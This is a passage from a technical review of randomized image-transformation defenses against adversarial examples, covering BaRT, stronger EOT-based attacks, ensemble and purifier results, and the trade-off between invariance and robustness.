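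They chose these values by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. Each trial trained a network on part of the data and measured its accuracy under a short attack. One search ran for up to 160 trials and took about two days on two GPUs. The final Imagenette defense had 18 transformations and drew 14 of them per image. It classified 20 transformed copies and averaged their class probabilities, which gave better clean accuracy than the majority vote that BaRT uses.

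The pool allows about 267 trillion (18!/4!) ordered selections, over twenty times the largest count for BaRT. The defense classified 89.04% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy was still 70.79% under PGD with EOT.

### How the stronger attack works

The attack is still a form of PGD, but nearly every change to it aims to reduce the variance of the gradient across draws. For smooth, convex problems, the error of a gradient search after T steps shrinks roughly like

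1/T + σ/√T,

where σ measures how much the gradient varies from draw to draw. Once the second term dominates, halving σ is worth four times as many steps. Neural networks aren't convex, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attacks with less variable gradients were also the more successful ones.

EOT normally draws a new selection and order of transformations for every copy of the image. The new attack draws one sequence at each step and uses it for all the copies, varying only the settings and whether each transformation is switched on. This biases each step toward one sequence, but the next step draws another. This change alone cut accuracy under PGD with EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%.

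The measured variance of the gradient signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. A sign is always +1 or −1, so its variance would be 1 if the draws split evenly between the two. If all pixels behaved alike, 0.97 would mean that about 59% of draws agreed on a pixel's sign, and 0.94 would mean about 62%. Such small gains add up over thousands of pixels and many steps.

**A loss on the averaged scores.** Ordinary EOT averages the cross-entropy loss over the copies, and each copy's gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. A copy whose true class has probability 0.999 gets a weight of 0.001, while one with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, or 500 times as much. A few copies that the classifier is already unsure about can therefore dominate the average gradient.

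The new attack first averages the classifier's raw scores over all n copies, before any conversion to probabilities:

F = (1/n) · [ f(t(x; θ₁)) + … + f(t(x; θₙ)) ].

It then maximizes the gap between the highest wrong score and the score of the true class y:

max over j ≠ y of Fⱼ − F_y.

Every copy now has the same weight, and confident copies no longer have vanishing gradients. With 200 steps, raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 20 improved this attack, lowering accuracy from 70.67% to 62.48%. The same increase did not improve ordinary EOT, where accuracy was 74.81% with 5 draws and 76.06% with 20.

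**More weight on skip connections.** The networks in these tests are ResNets, which consist of blocks that compute z + r(z). Each block passes its input z along unchanged through a skip connection and adds a learned correction r(z). When z is a single number, the block's derivative is 1 + r′(z). The attack uses 1 + 0.5 · r′(z) instead, so a path through four corrections has one-sixteenth of its usual weight, while a path through skip connections only keeps its full weight.

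Other researchers had devised this method for transfer attacks, because the gradient along skip connections preserves simple image information that different networks share. EOT is also partly a transfer attack, so gradients that depend less on the details of one random draw should help it too. After 800 steps, the method lowered accuracy from 58.26% to 51.68%. Sitawarin and colleagues tried three other techniques for improving transfer, which weakened the attack in nearly every setting.

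**Aggregated momentum.** Plain PGD follows only the latest gradient. With momentum, the attacker keeps a running velocity v and updates it at each step with the new gradient signs g:

v ← μv + g.

The constant μ determines how slowly old gradients fade. If the noise in successive gradients is independent, μ = 0.9 reduces it as much as averaging 19 gradients, and μ = 0.99 as much as averaging 199, without any extra gradient computations. But a large μ also keeps gradients from when the image looked different, so the best value varies from one defense to another. The new attack keeps six velocities with different constants and moves the image by their average, so the attacker doesn't have to find the best value. Any number of velocities from four upward worked about equally well.

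### From 71% to 6%

The table shows the tuned defenses' accuracy, in percent, under each attack. The budget was 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04 | 81.12 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46 | 61.13 |
| PGD with EOT | 70.79 | 33.83 |
| New attack | 6.34 | 29.91 |

On Imagenette, the new attack reduced accuracy to below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Momentum contributed the most. Aggregated momentum without the new loss lowered accuracy to 23%, though much more slowly. Accuracy fell only to 51% when the attack used the new loss and the skip-connection method but no momentum. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy leveled off, and Sitawarin and colleagues advise using at least a few thousand against defenses of this kind.

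On CIFAR-10, the new attack improved on PGD with EOT by only four points. Either the older attack had already found most of the adversarial examples, or both attacks missed some. Of the two defenses, only this one kept substantial robust accuracy.

AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, failed badly, measuring 85% robust accuracy for a defense that keeps 6%. One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image after the first misclassification. That is enough against a deterministic classifier, but a random one may have misclassified the image by chance. Even when a single misclassification during the attack was enough to count an image as broken, robust accuracy was still 77.34%. AutoAttack's special mode for random defenses did worse than its standard mode, leaving robust accuracy at 88.62%.

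Sitawarin and colleagues also ran a 200-step attack, with 20 draws per step, on defenses that used only one kind of transformation. Accuracy fell to 0% for blurs, color changes, edge detection and general changes of style such as sharpening. It fell to 0.83% for geometric changes, 3.56% for compression and 8.35% for added noise, and they expected more steps to bring these to zero as well. A similar attack without momentum, run for the same number of steps on the full mixture, left accuracy at 59.61%. Mixing transformations therefore made the attack much slower, but a longer and better attack still succeeded on Imagenette.

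The 6% does not measure BaRT's accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues ran their strongest attack only on their own differentiable defense, and the lowest accuracy they report for their rebuilt BaRT is 25%. That result came from an attack of only 40 steps, so the true figure is probably lower, but they did not show that it is close to zero. An attacker would also still need a way through the non-differentiable transformations. The rebuilt BaRT left out seam carving because of a patent, one denoising method because the published code was incomplete, and another because it was too slow. It was tested on 1,000 images from ten classes, while the original had 1,000 classes.

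### The comparison with adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues compared their random defense with two deterministic networks. One used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and the other used TRADES, a variant that balances robust accuracy against clean accuracy. They also trained the random defense on adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
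|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41 | 0.00 | 95.10 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 78.25 | 37.10 | 81.90 | 45.30 |
| TRADES | 87.43 | 33.19 | 81.26 | 46.89 |
| Random transformations | 89.04 | 6.34 | 81.12 | 29.91 |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83 | 8.68 | 80.69 | 41.30 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES had almost the same clean accuracy as the random transformations, and its robust accuracy was 17 points higher. On Imagenette, its clean accuracy was less than two points lower and its robust accuracy was 27 points higher. BaRT's 24-fold advantage over adversarial training therefore disappears with a better attack on the random defense and better adversarially trained networks.

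Combining random transformations with adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 but by only about two on Imagenette. The paper's abstract reports "a large robustness gain", while the main text describes the Imagenette result as virtually no improvement. The likely cause is that the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding. Sitawarin and colleagues trained with 50 steps of their new attack. Ten steps of PGD are usually enough to train a deterministic network, but this defense takes over 1,000 steps to break, so 50 steps produce weak examples. Training with 1,000-step attacks might work, but they did not have the resources to try it.

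*Trustworthy Machine Learning* still counted BaRT among the best defenses in 2023, citing the original results. The re-evaluation had appeared a year earlier.

### A test with 33 transformations

In 2024, Liu, DiValentin and colleagues asked in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks* whether a large random combination of transformations is always a strong defense. They collected 33 transformations, including all of BaRT's, and tested them singly, in pairs and in sets of five from different groups. Their system only detects attacked images, using the same method as feature squeezing, and doesn't try to classify them correctly.

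Against PGD on an Inception v3 network, 9% of the combinations detected no adversarial examples, and 32% detected fewer than half. Some of these weak combinations had five or more transformations. One of them used JPEG compression, a disturbance of the wave components, a color shift, Gaussian noise and color reduction. A defender who picks combinations at random will sometimes get a weak one.

Liu and colleagues instead recommend choosing three strong transformations from a list of four smoothing or denoising filters and random rescaling. On CIFAR-10, these sets of three detected all the adversarial examples in 65 of 70 tests and at least 96% in the other five. The results on ImageNet were similar.

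These figures are hard to compare with BaRT's because the classifiers were not retrained on transformed images and none of the listed attacks averaged over random draws. The paper also gives no false-alarm rates for the recommended sets. Those rates matter because a filter that changes the classifier's answer on most images, clean or attacked, would score close to 100% on detection but be useless in practice.

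Liu and colleagues also found PGD to be a stronger attack than BPDA. Like the warning signs described earlier, this suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. Xu and colleagues had already found that smoothing filters did well against attackers who ignored them, and the near-perfect detection rates may show little more than that.

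## Whether different transformations have different weaknesses

BaRT's designers hoped that no single perturbation would get through ten transformations in random order. Their reasoning, which other defenses share, has three steps:

1. The attacker has to submit an image before the defender draws the transformation, so one perturbation must fool the classifier under most draws.
2. A perturbation that works under one transformation tends to fail under others.
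3. Perturbations that work under nearly all of them are therefore rarer, larger or harder to find.

The first step follows from the order of events, at least if the defender classifies a single copy of the image. The other two are claims about particular transformations and networks, and can be false no matter how long the list of transformations is.

### Different operations and different weaknesses

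Two transformations can work differently and still let the same perturbations through. JPEG compression and blurring, for example, both mostly preserve coarse patterns, so a coarse perturbation may survive either one.

Suppose an attacker can change each of two pixels by up to 0.1, and the defender tosses a coin to choose between t₁ and t₂. After t₁, the classifier is wrong if the first pixel has risen by at least 0.08. The table shows three possibilities for t₂.

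| After t₂, the classifier is wrong if | Attacker's best perturbation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| the first pixel has risen by at least 0.08 | raise the first pixel | 100% |
| the second pixel has risen by at least 0.08 | raise both pixels | 100% |
| the first pixel has fallen by at least 0.08 | raise or lower the first pixel | 50% |

In the top row, t₁ and t₂ may be completely different operations, but they have the same weakness, so a perturbation that works under one always works under the other. In the middle row, the weaknesses differ, as the argument for diversity assumes, and raising only the first pixel works under t₁ but fails under t₂. But the attacker can raise both pixels within the budget, so the defender gains nothing. The coin toss helps the defender only in the bottom row, where the two weaknesses conflict.

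The results also depend on the attacker's budget. If the limit were a Euclidean length of 0.1, the attacker could not raise both pixels by 0.08, because that change has a length of 0.113, and the middle row would also give 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each classifier. Let p be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but not both with the same perturbation. Random choice beats the better of the two classifiers if and only if

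p > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best choice is then to pick between the classifiers with a fair coin flip, which gives an error rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − p). If the attacker can fool each classifier on 60% of images and p is 20%, this lowers the error rate from 60% to 50%. The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifiers, so it also covers one network behind two different transformations.

If M classifiers are all equally easy to fool, choosing among them at random can't lower the error rate below η/M. An attacker who always defeats each of ten transformations separately could therefore, in principle, be held to a 10% success rate against a random choice among them. That would require all ten weaknesses to conflict with one another, and Dbouk and Shanbhag consider a large p hard to achieve even for two classifiers, because perturbations transfer so readily. They adversarially trained four ResNet-18 networks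 from different random starting weights and chose among them at random. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.43%, compared with 48.72% for a single network.

Weaknesses that really conflict can also mislead an evaluator. In the bottom row of the table, the gradients for t₁ and t₂ point in opposite directions. If they are equally large, their average is zero and EOT makes no progress, although a step in either direction would succeed half the time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes a related problem for linear classifiers, where attacking the averaged loss amounts to running PGD on a single auxiliary classifier that the defender never uses.

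### Combining weak defenses

*ATHENA* (2020) trains a separate classifier for each of many transformations and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. The best transformation depended on the attack, and no two or three of them worked against every attack, so the paper proposes using many weak defenses that make up for one another's failures. But an attacker who knows the defense isn't limited to the attacks the paper tested, and can search directly for a perturbation that gets past all the transformations.

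*Adversarial Example Defenses* tested three combined defenses in 2017 by searching for the smallest perturbation that would fool each one, assuming the attacker knew the whole system. If combining defenses helps, that perturbation should be much larger than the one needed to fool the strongest component alone.

One defense was the early version of the feature-squeezing detector, which used rounding and a median filter. Another used a general digit classifier and specialists trained on only some of the digits. To pass as clean, an adversarial image had to get the same wrong answer from the general classifier and every specialist trained on that digit. The last combined three detectors that different researchers had designed independently, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it.

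The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Defense | Dataset | Undefended | Components | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | Rounding 3.86, median filter 1.57 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | Rounding 0.945, median filter 0.205 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
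| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

On MNIST, defeating the squeezing detector took perturbations 23% longer than defeating rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations found against the detector were shorter than those found against rounding alone. An image that passes the detector will nearly always fool the classifier after rounding, so the attack on rounding alone must have missed shorter perturbations. All these lengths are therefore best read as upper limits on the perturbation needed.

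The perturbations for the three detectors became about 60% longer but stayed tiny. On CIFAR-10, a length of 0.18 spread over an image's 3,072 values is a typical change of 0.8/255 per value. On MNIST, a length of 4.76 is a typical change of 0.17 per pixel, which people can easily see, although the paper calls this length "still very small".

The team explained that the detectors failed because perturbations transferred between them. Perturbations built to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third 92% to 96% of the time. Transfer was much weaker in the other directions. Perturbations built against the third detector evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, and perturbations built against one of those two evaded the other in about half of cases. So perturbations often failed to transfer, as one would expect from the argument for diversity, but a small perturbation that evaded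 all three detectors still existed. This resembles the middle row of the two-pixel example.

Variety can still make the attacker's task harder, even when it comes from a single operation with different settings. Xu and colleagues considered a defender who rounds MNIST digits to black and white at a random threshold. When their attacker prepared for thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, the average length of successful untargeted perturbations rose from 2.80 to 3.63. A pixel has to move further to end up on the wrong side of all three thresholds. The attack succeeded 46.5% of the time, and many of the images became unrecognizable.

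### Perturbations that carry over between purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of how attacks transfer between transformations. They placed eight transformations, one at a time, in front of the same ResNet-50. Three were simple: a mean filter, Gaussian noise followed by a blur, and JPEG at quality 20. The other five were diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and use a generative model to remove it.

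The attacker had the ResNet-50 but could not see or query the transformation in front of it. They built each perturbation on a substitute system with a different transformation, then submitted it to the real system. The main substitute transformation was DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier. The attack used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, averaging over five draws per step. The table gives success rates in percent on 500 ImageNet-type images.

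| Transformation attacked | No substitute, PGD on the classifier | DDIM | Mean filter | Noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 87.6 | 51.4 | 72.4 |
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Noise and blur | 32.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 82.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 | 44.4 | 54.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
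| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 | 16.2 |

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.4% with DDIM as the substitute. That average includes the undefended classifier; without it, the average over the eight transformations is 79.5%. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against all eight.

Perturbations built through DDIM worked against filters, JPEG and diffusion purifiers alike. Those built through a mean filter hardly worked against four of the five diffusion purifiers, so a defender who looked only at the last two columns might conclude that filters and diffusion purifiers have different weaknesses. But the attacker chooses the substitute and could choose DDIM, so adding a filter to a pool of diffusion purifiers would have made this attack easier.

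Wang and colleagues conclude that random switching between modules may fail if the modules share weaknesses. They argue this without testing it, but the attack's success rate against random switching can be estimated directly from their figures. If a defender picked one of the eight modules at random for each image, the expected success rate would be the average across the modules, 79.5%. If the defender always used ContrastDiff, the same attack would succeed 58.0% of the time.

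How far these results extend depends on the shared classifier. Wang and colleagues point out that sharing it doesn't guarantee transfer, since the mean filter shared it too and was a worse substitute than DDIM. But the shared classifier may still be necessary for transfer this strong, because none of the purifier experiments changed it. In a separate test at the same budget, PGD perturbations built on the undefended ResNet-50 fooled three undefended networks of other types only 2.8% of the time on average. Among four adversarially trained networks, the average was 5.8%. Sharing one classifier is realistic for defenses like BaRT, which use the same network for every draw. The results are less informative about a system like *ATHENA*, which has a separate network for each transformation.

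To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues drew up what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. They added five random patterns of ±16/255 to an image and recorded how the purifier's output changed at each pixel and color, averaging over ten runs to remove the purifier's own randomness. Each location then got one of three labels:

- 0 if the output never changed by more than 2/255
- −1 if it always changed by more than that in the same direction, although the added noise had gone both ways
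- +1 otherwise, meaning that the output still depended on the perturbation

The maps of any two purifiers were positively similar, and many pairs were strongly similar. Stronger purifiers had fewer sensitive locations. Wang and colleagues infer that a perturbation built through a strong purifier uses the few locations where weaker ones are also vulnerable, while one built through a weak purifier relies partly on locations where a strong one would smooth it away. This fits the asymmetric transfer in the table.

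The maps are weaker evidence than the transfer rates, however. They show where a purifier is sensitive, but not which direction the attacker needs to change the input. In the bottom row of the two-pixel example, both transformations are sensitive to the same pixel, yet no perturbation works under both. Some similarity is also expected between unrelated maps. If two such maps each had +1 at a random 80% of locations and 0 elsewhere, their cosine similarity would be about 0.8.

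Attackers who work from a substitute model can also vary the input. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) notes that many transfer attacks resize, shift, mix or rotate the image and combine the gradients, which makes the perturbation less dependent on one input pattern or model. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that varying the input can weaken attacks built on robust substitutes, so an evaluator who does this by default may overestimate a defense. Wang and colleagues' attack did not vary the input in this way.

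### Noise and bilateral filters

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, give a reason why two transformations should have different weaknesses. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbors, giving more weight to those of similar color, which smooths out noise but keeps edges sharp.

Their argument concerns the shape of the regions around an image where the classifier is wrong. An ideal filter shrinks every perturbation, so an attack can succeed only if one of these regions comes close to the original image. For a region of fixed volume, the worst shape for the filter is a long, thin filament that reaches toward the image. Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction, which would usually carry it out of a thin filament but not out of a thick ball. To defeat both defenses, a region would have to be thick and close to the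 image, which takes more volume. The argument addresses whether the defenses have different weaknesses, not just whether they perform different operations, but it assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, and real filters alter them.

Stalder and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the filter, the noise or both. Under an attack that averaged over draws of the noise, robust accuracy was 0.2% without preprocessing, 1.2% with the filter, 12.0% with noise and 18.9% with noise followed by the filter. The separate gains add up to 12.8 points, while the combination gained 18.7. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains under four of the five attacks in this comparison.

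None of these attacks was very demanding. The averaging attack used 50 steps with only two draws per step, and the ordinary iterative attacks used ten steps without averaging. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.18, about six times the budget. A longer attack could well reduce these figures, as longer attacks did for Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack for their own defense. It leaves out the noise and attacks the filtered image, on the grounds that the noise averages to zero. But a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel colors, including the noise, so filtering an image without noise doesn't give the average of the filtered noisy images, and the attack targets a slightly different system. At the standard budget, the preprocessing still added at least 5.5 points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks under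 this attack and the others. The gains at larger budgets mostly disappeared under the custom attack, and Stalder and colleagues suspect the filter had been hiding gradients there.

The extra gain from combining noise and the filter also mostly disappeared on Imagenet10, a ten-class set of larger photographs. Under the averaging attack, accuracy was 11.5% without preprocessing, 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise and 37.1% with both. Stalder and colleagues think each method alone may already have reached a ceiling. It is equally possible that noise and filtering stop mostly the same perturbations on these images.

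### Several resolutions and many layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) looked for different weaknesses inside a single network. Their defense shrinks each image to several resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and color changes to each version, and feeds all the versions to the network at once. It also trains a small classifier on each of the network's internal layers and combines their predictions.

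They had measured how well attacks carry over between layers. With a budget of 8/255, perturbations that fooled the final layer of a ResNet152 left the answers from most earlier layers nearly unchanged. Attacks on early layers mainly affected early layers, and attacks on middle layers mainly affected middle ones. This is direct evidence that perturbations built for one layer tend to fail at others. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the results don't rule out a single perturbation that fools most layers at once.

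Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, because an attacker could defeat an ordinary average by making one layer extremely confident. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, and then, for each class, subtracts the highest score that any layer gives it. The final score for a class is the third-highest of the resulting values, so one or two fooled layers cannot decide the result. A combination of three such models, without adversarial training, had robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

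In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed an adversarial example near every image. The original attack found it only 60% of the time. They then trained single models with the public code and strengthened the attack step by step. The table shows accuracy in percent on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

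| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a version with plain averaging | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result from two attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

For some of their attacks, Zhang and colleagues built the perturbations against an ordinary average of the layers instead of CrossMax, the defense's voting rule, and then tested them on the real defense. Perturbations that fooled the average usually fooled CrossMax too, and this approach worked much better than attacking CrossMax directly. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from CrossMax hiding the gradients.

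An earlier version of this evaluation reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the budget of 8/255 to each round's starting image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

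Fort also tested a stronger version of the defense with all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack. He questions whether every remaining successful attack should count against the defense. When he showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong class as the model. Two images are too few to show how often this happens. Even if Fort's figure is confirmed, it is less than half of the original 48%, and well below the 42.67% that he and Lakshminarayanan had listed for the best adversarially trained network.

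## Invariance: why retraining on transformed images weakens the protection

Transformations strong enough to disrupt an attack also reduce the network's accuracy on clean images. When Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network classified only 14.7% of them correctly, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Defenders who use this much randomness therefore retrain the network on transformed images, as in BaRT. The retrained network recognizes an image under many transformations, but it may also respond to the attacker's perturbation under all of them.

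### A network that ignores the transformation

Gao and colleagues call a classifier invariant to a family of transformations if none of them ever changes its answer. If F(x) is the class that the network predicts,

F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every θ and every x.

Suppose a defender rotates each image by a random angle, and the network has learned to assign an image the same label at every angle. Rotation then never changes whether an image fools the network, so the attacker can leave it out and run ordinary PGD on the network alone. The defender needs some invariance to avoid mistakes on clean images, but perfect invariance makes the transformation useless as a defense.

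It may be possible to retrain a network without weakening the protection. The definition of invariance covers both ordinary and attacked images, but retraining normally uses transformed versions of clean photographs, so it need not make the network invariant to transformations of attacked images. Ideally, transforming an image would change the network's prediction only if the image had been attacked. Gao and colleagues name this as a goal for future defenses, but the defenses they retrained did not achieve it.

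### A model with one number per image

Gao and colleagues quantify the dilemma exactly by reducing each image to a single number x. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and x is normally distributed around its class label with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier predicts the sign of x, so it is right with probability Φ(1), or 84%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

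An attacker who can change x by ε = 0.5 pushes it toward the other class. The classifier still gets an image of class +1 right only if x was above 0.5 before the attack, which has probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack, here 69/84, or 82%. The more usual definition would give 69%, because its denominator also includes the images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

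The defender now adds a random number θ with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier answers with the sign of x + θ. The sum has a standard deviation of √2 and is centered on 2 for class +1 and on 0 for class −1. The classifier therefore gets half of class −1 wrong, and its clean accuracy is

½ [ Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2) ] = ½ (50% + 92%) = 71%.

Under attack, its accuracy is ½ [ Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2) ], or 61%. The share of correct answers that survive has risen to 86%.

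Retraining moves the class boundary from 0 to 1, halfway between the two shifted centers. Clean accuracy recovers to Φ(1/√2), or 76%, but the share of answers that survive falls to 84%.

Finally, the defender takes a majority vote over many draws. For an image of class +1 with x = 0.3, a single draw is right 62% of the time. Out of 500 draws, about 309 will be right, so the majority almost certainly is. If x = −0.3, the majority is almost certainly wrong. The vote therefore reproduces the sign of x, which is also what the undefended classifier outputs. The table gives all figures in percent.

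| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| After retraining | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| After retraining and voting | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

The middle column shows the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe, in which the defense gains robustness by making the classifier less invariant and loses it as the defender restores accuracy. The last column, the product of the other two, shows the opposite pattern. Adding the random number lowers accuracy under attack by eight points, and retraining and voting restore them. The defended classifier does not get more attacked images right than the undefended one at any stage.

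The defense raises the survival rate partly because the rate excludes clean images that the defended model already misclassifies. In class −1, the defended model misclassifies half of the clean images, and only 72% of its correct answers survive the attack, a lower share than without the defense. In class +1, 93% survive.

The comparison in the last column reverses against a stronger attacker. With ε = 1.5, accuracy under attack is 31% for the undefended classifier and 39% with the random number. Both are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so this result gives little reason to use the defense.

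### The theorem

Gao and colleagues prove that the trade-off is strict in this model, under four assumptions:

- The defense adds a normally distributed θ with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier answers with the sign of x + θ − k.
- Retraining changes only the boundary k, which moves toward its best value, 1.
- The defender adds voting only after retraining, and uses a very large number of votes.
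- The attacker's budget ε is 1.

Invariance is measured by how often the defended classifier gives the same answer as the undefended one. As k approaches 1, this agreement strictly rises, and the share of correct answers that survive an attack strictly falls. Voting then raises the agreement to 100% and returns that share to the undefended classifier's level.

The choice of ε = 1 makes the result weaker than it looks. Before voting, accuracy under attack is

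½ [ Φ((k − 1)/√2) + Φ((1 − k)/√2) ],

which is exactly 50% for every k, because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1. The survival rate is therefore 50% divided by the clean accuracy. It falls from 70.4% at k = 0 to 65.8% at k = 1 only because clean accuracy rises from 71% to 76%. The theorem is correct, but in this setting retraining doesn't cost the defender a single right answer under attack. It supports a different conclusion that Gao and colleagues also draw, which is that the apparent robustness of these defenses comes from the errors they introduce.

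### Retraining real networks

Gao and colleagues tested the trade-off on Imagenette with a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of clean images correctly. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations in random order: added noise, two kinds of blur, a swirl, color reduction and the removal of random wave components. The defense classified each image by majority vote over 500 transformed copies. They attacked it with 200 steps of a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and no averaging over random draws of the transformations.

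After 30 passes through the transformed training images, clean accuracy was above 90% for every number of transformations, but the attack succeeded on nearly 100% of images, far more than before retraining. A defender can't keep both clean accuracy and protection by stopping the retraining early, because most of the protection had disappeared before clean accuracy recovered.

Retraining also made the attack more successful when the defense used Gaussian noise instead of BaRT, but the effect was smaller. The attack on CIFAR-10 was targeted and used 100 steps with 20 draws per step. The table gives the results in percent.

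| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy before retraining | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

An attack success rate of zero means little when the network classifies only 10% or 12% of clean images correctly. Such a network probably gives nearly the same answer for every image, so an attacker can't steer it toward the target class and the defender can't use it. The resistance to attack that retraining removed therefore had no practical value.

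With the retrained networks, the targeted attack still failed on about 70% of images at a standard deviation of 0.25, and clean accuracy was 78%. Perhaps the networks did not become fully invariant to the noise, so the noise at test time still hindered the attack. Training on noisy images may also have made the networks themselves harder to fool, which can't happen in the one-number model.

### What the one-number model leaves out

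If a network F is invariant to a transformation, it gives the same output whether or not the input is transformed, so transforming inputs at test time adds no protection. This holds for any network and any transformation. But F here is the retrained network, and its invariance doesn't imply that it is as easy to fool as the original.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each image consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 90% of images. The second is +0.1 or −0.1, and its sign always matches. A network trained on clean images can rely on the second number and classify every clean image correctly. An attacker who can change each number by 0.2 can always flip the second number's sign, which reduces the network's accuracy to 0%.

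Now suppose the defender trains the network with added noise of standard deviation 1. The noise swamps the second number, so the network learns to rely almost entirely on the first. When tested without noise, the network is now 90% accurate on clean images and stays 90% accurate under attack, because a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into a negative number. The gain comes entirely from the training, so the defender doesn't need to add noise at test time.

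Some evidence suggests real networks can behave this way. Tramèr and colleagues found that ME-Net's remaining robustness came from its retrained network, not the preprocessing. Gao and colleagues observed that attacks on networks trained with more noise produced smoother perturbations, as expected if those networks relied less on fine detail. In their BaRT experiment, however, the attack on the retrained network almost always succeeded, so retraining doesn't always help in this way.

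Gao and colleagues expect their findings to apply to random preprocessing in general, and possibly to all random defenses. But they proved the strict trade-off only for the one-number model, and they tested only part of BaRT because the full version needed too much computation.

### Splitting the task into independent parts

Gao and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead split the task into independent subproblems, each of which a model can solve well alone, and choose among them at random. The parts could be frequency bands in speech recognition, different kinds of sensor data, or separate patches of an image. The defender could also send the input to a randomly chosen model from a set that doesn't share weaknesses. Clean accuracy would then not require invariance to a distorting transformation, because every part would contain enough information for the right answer.

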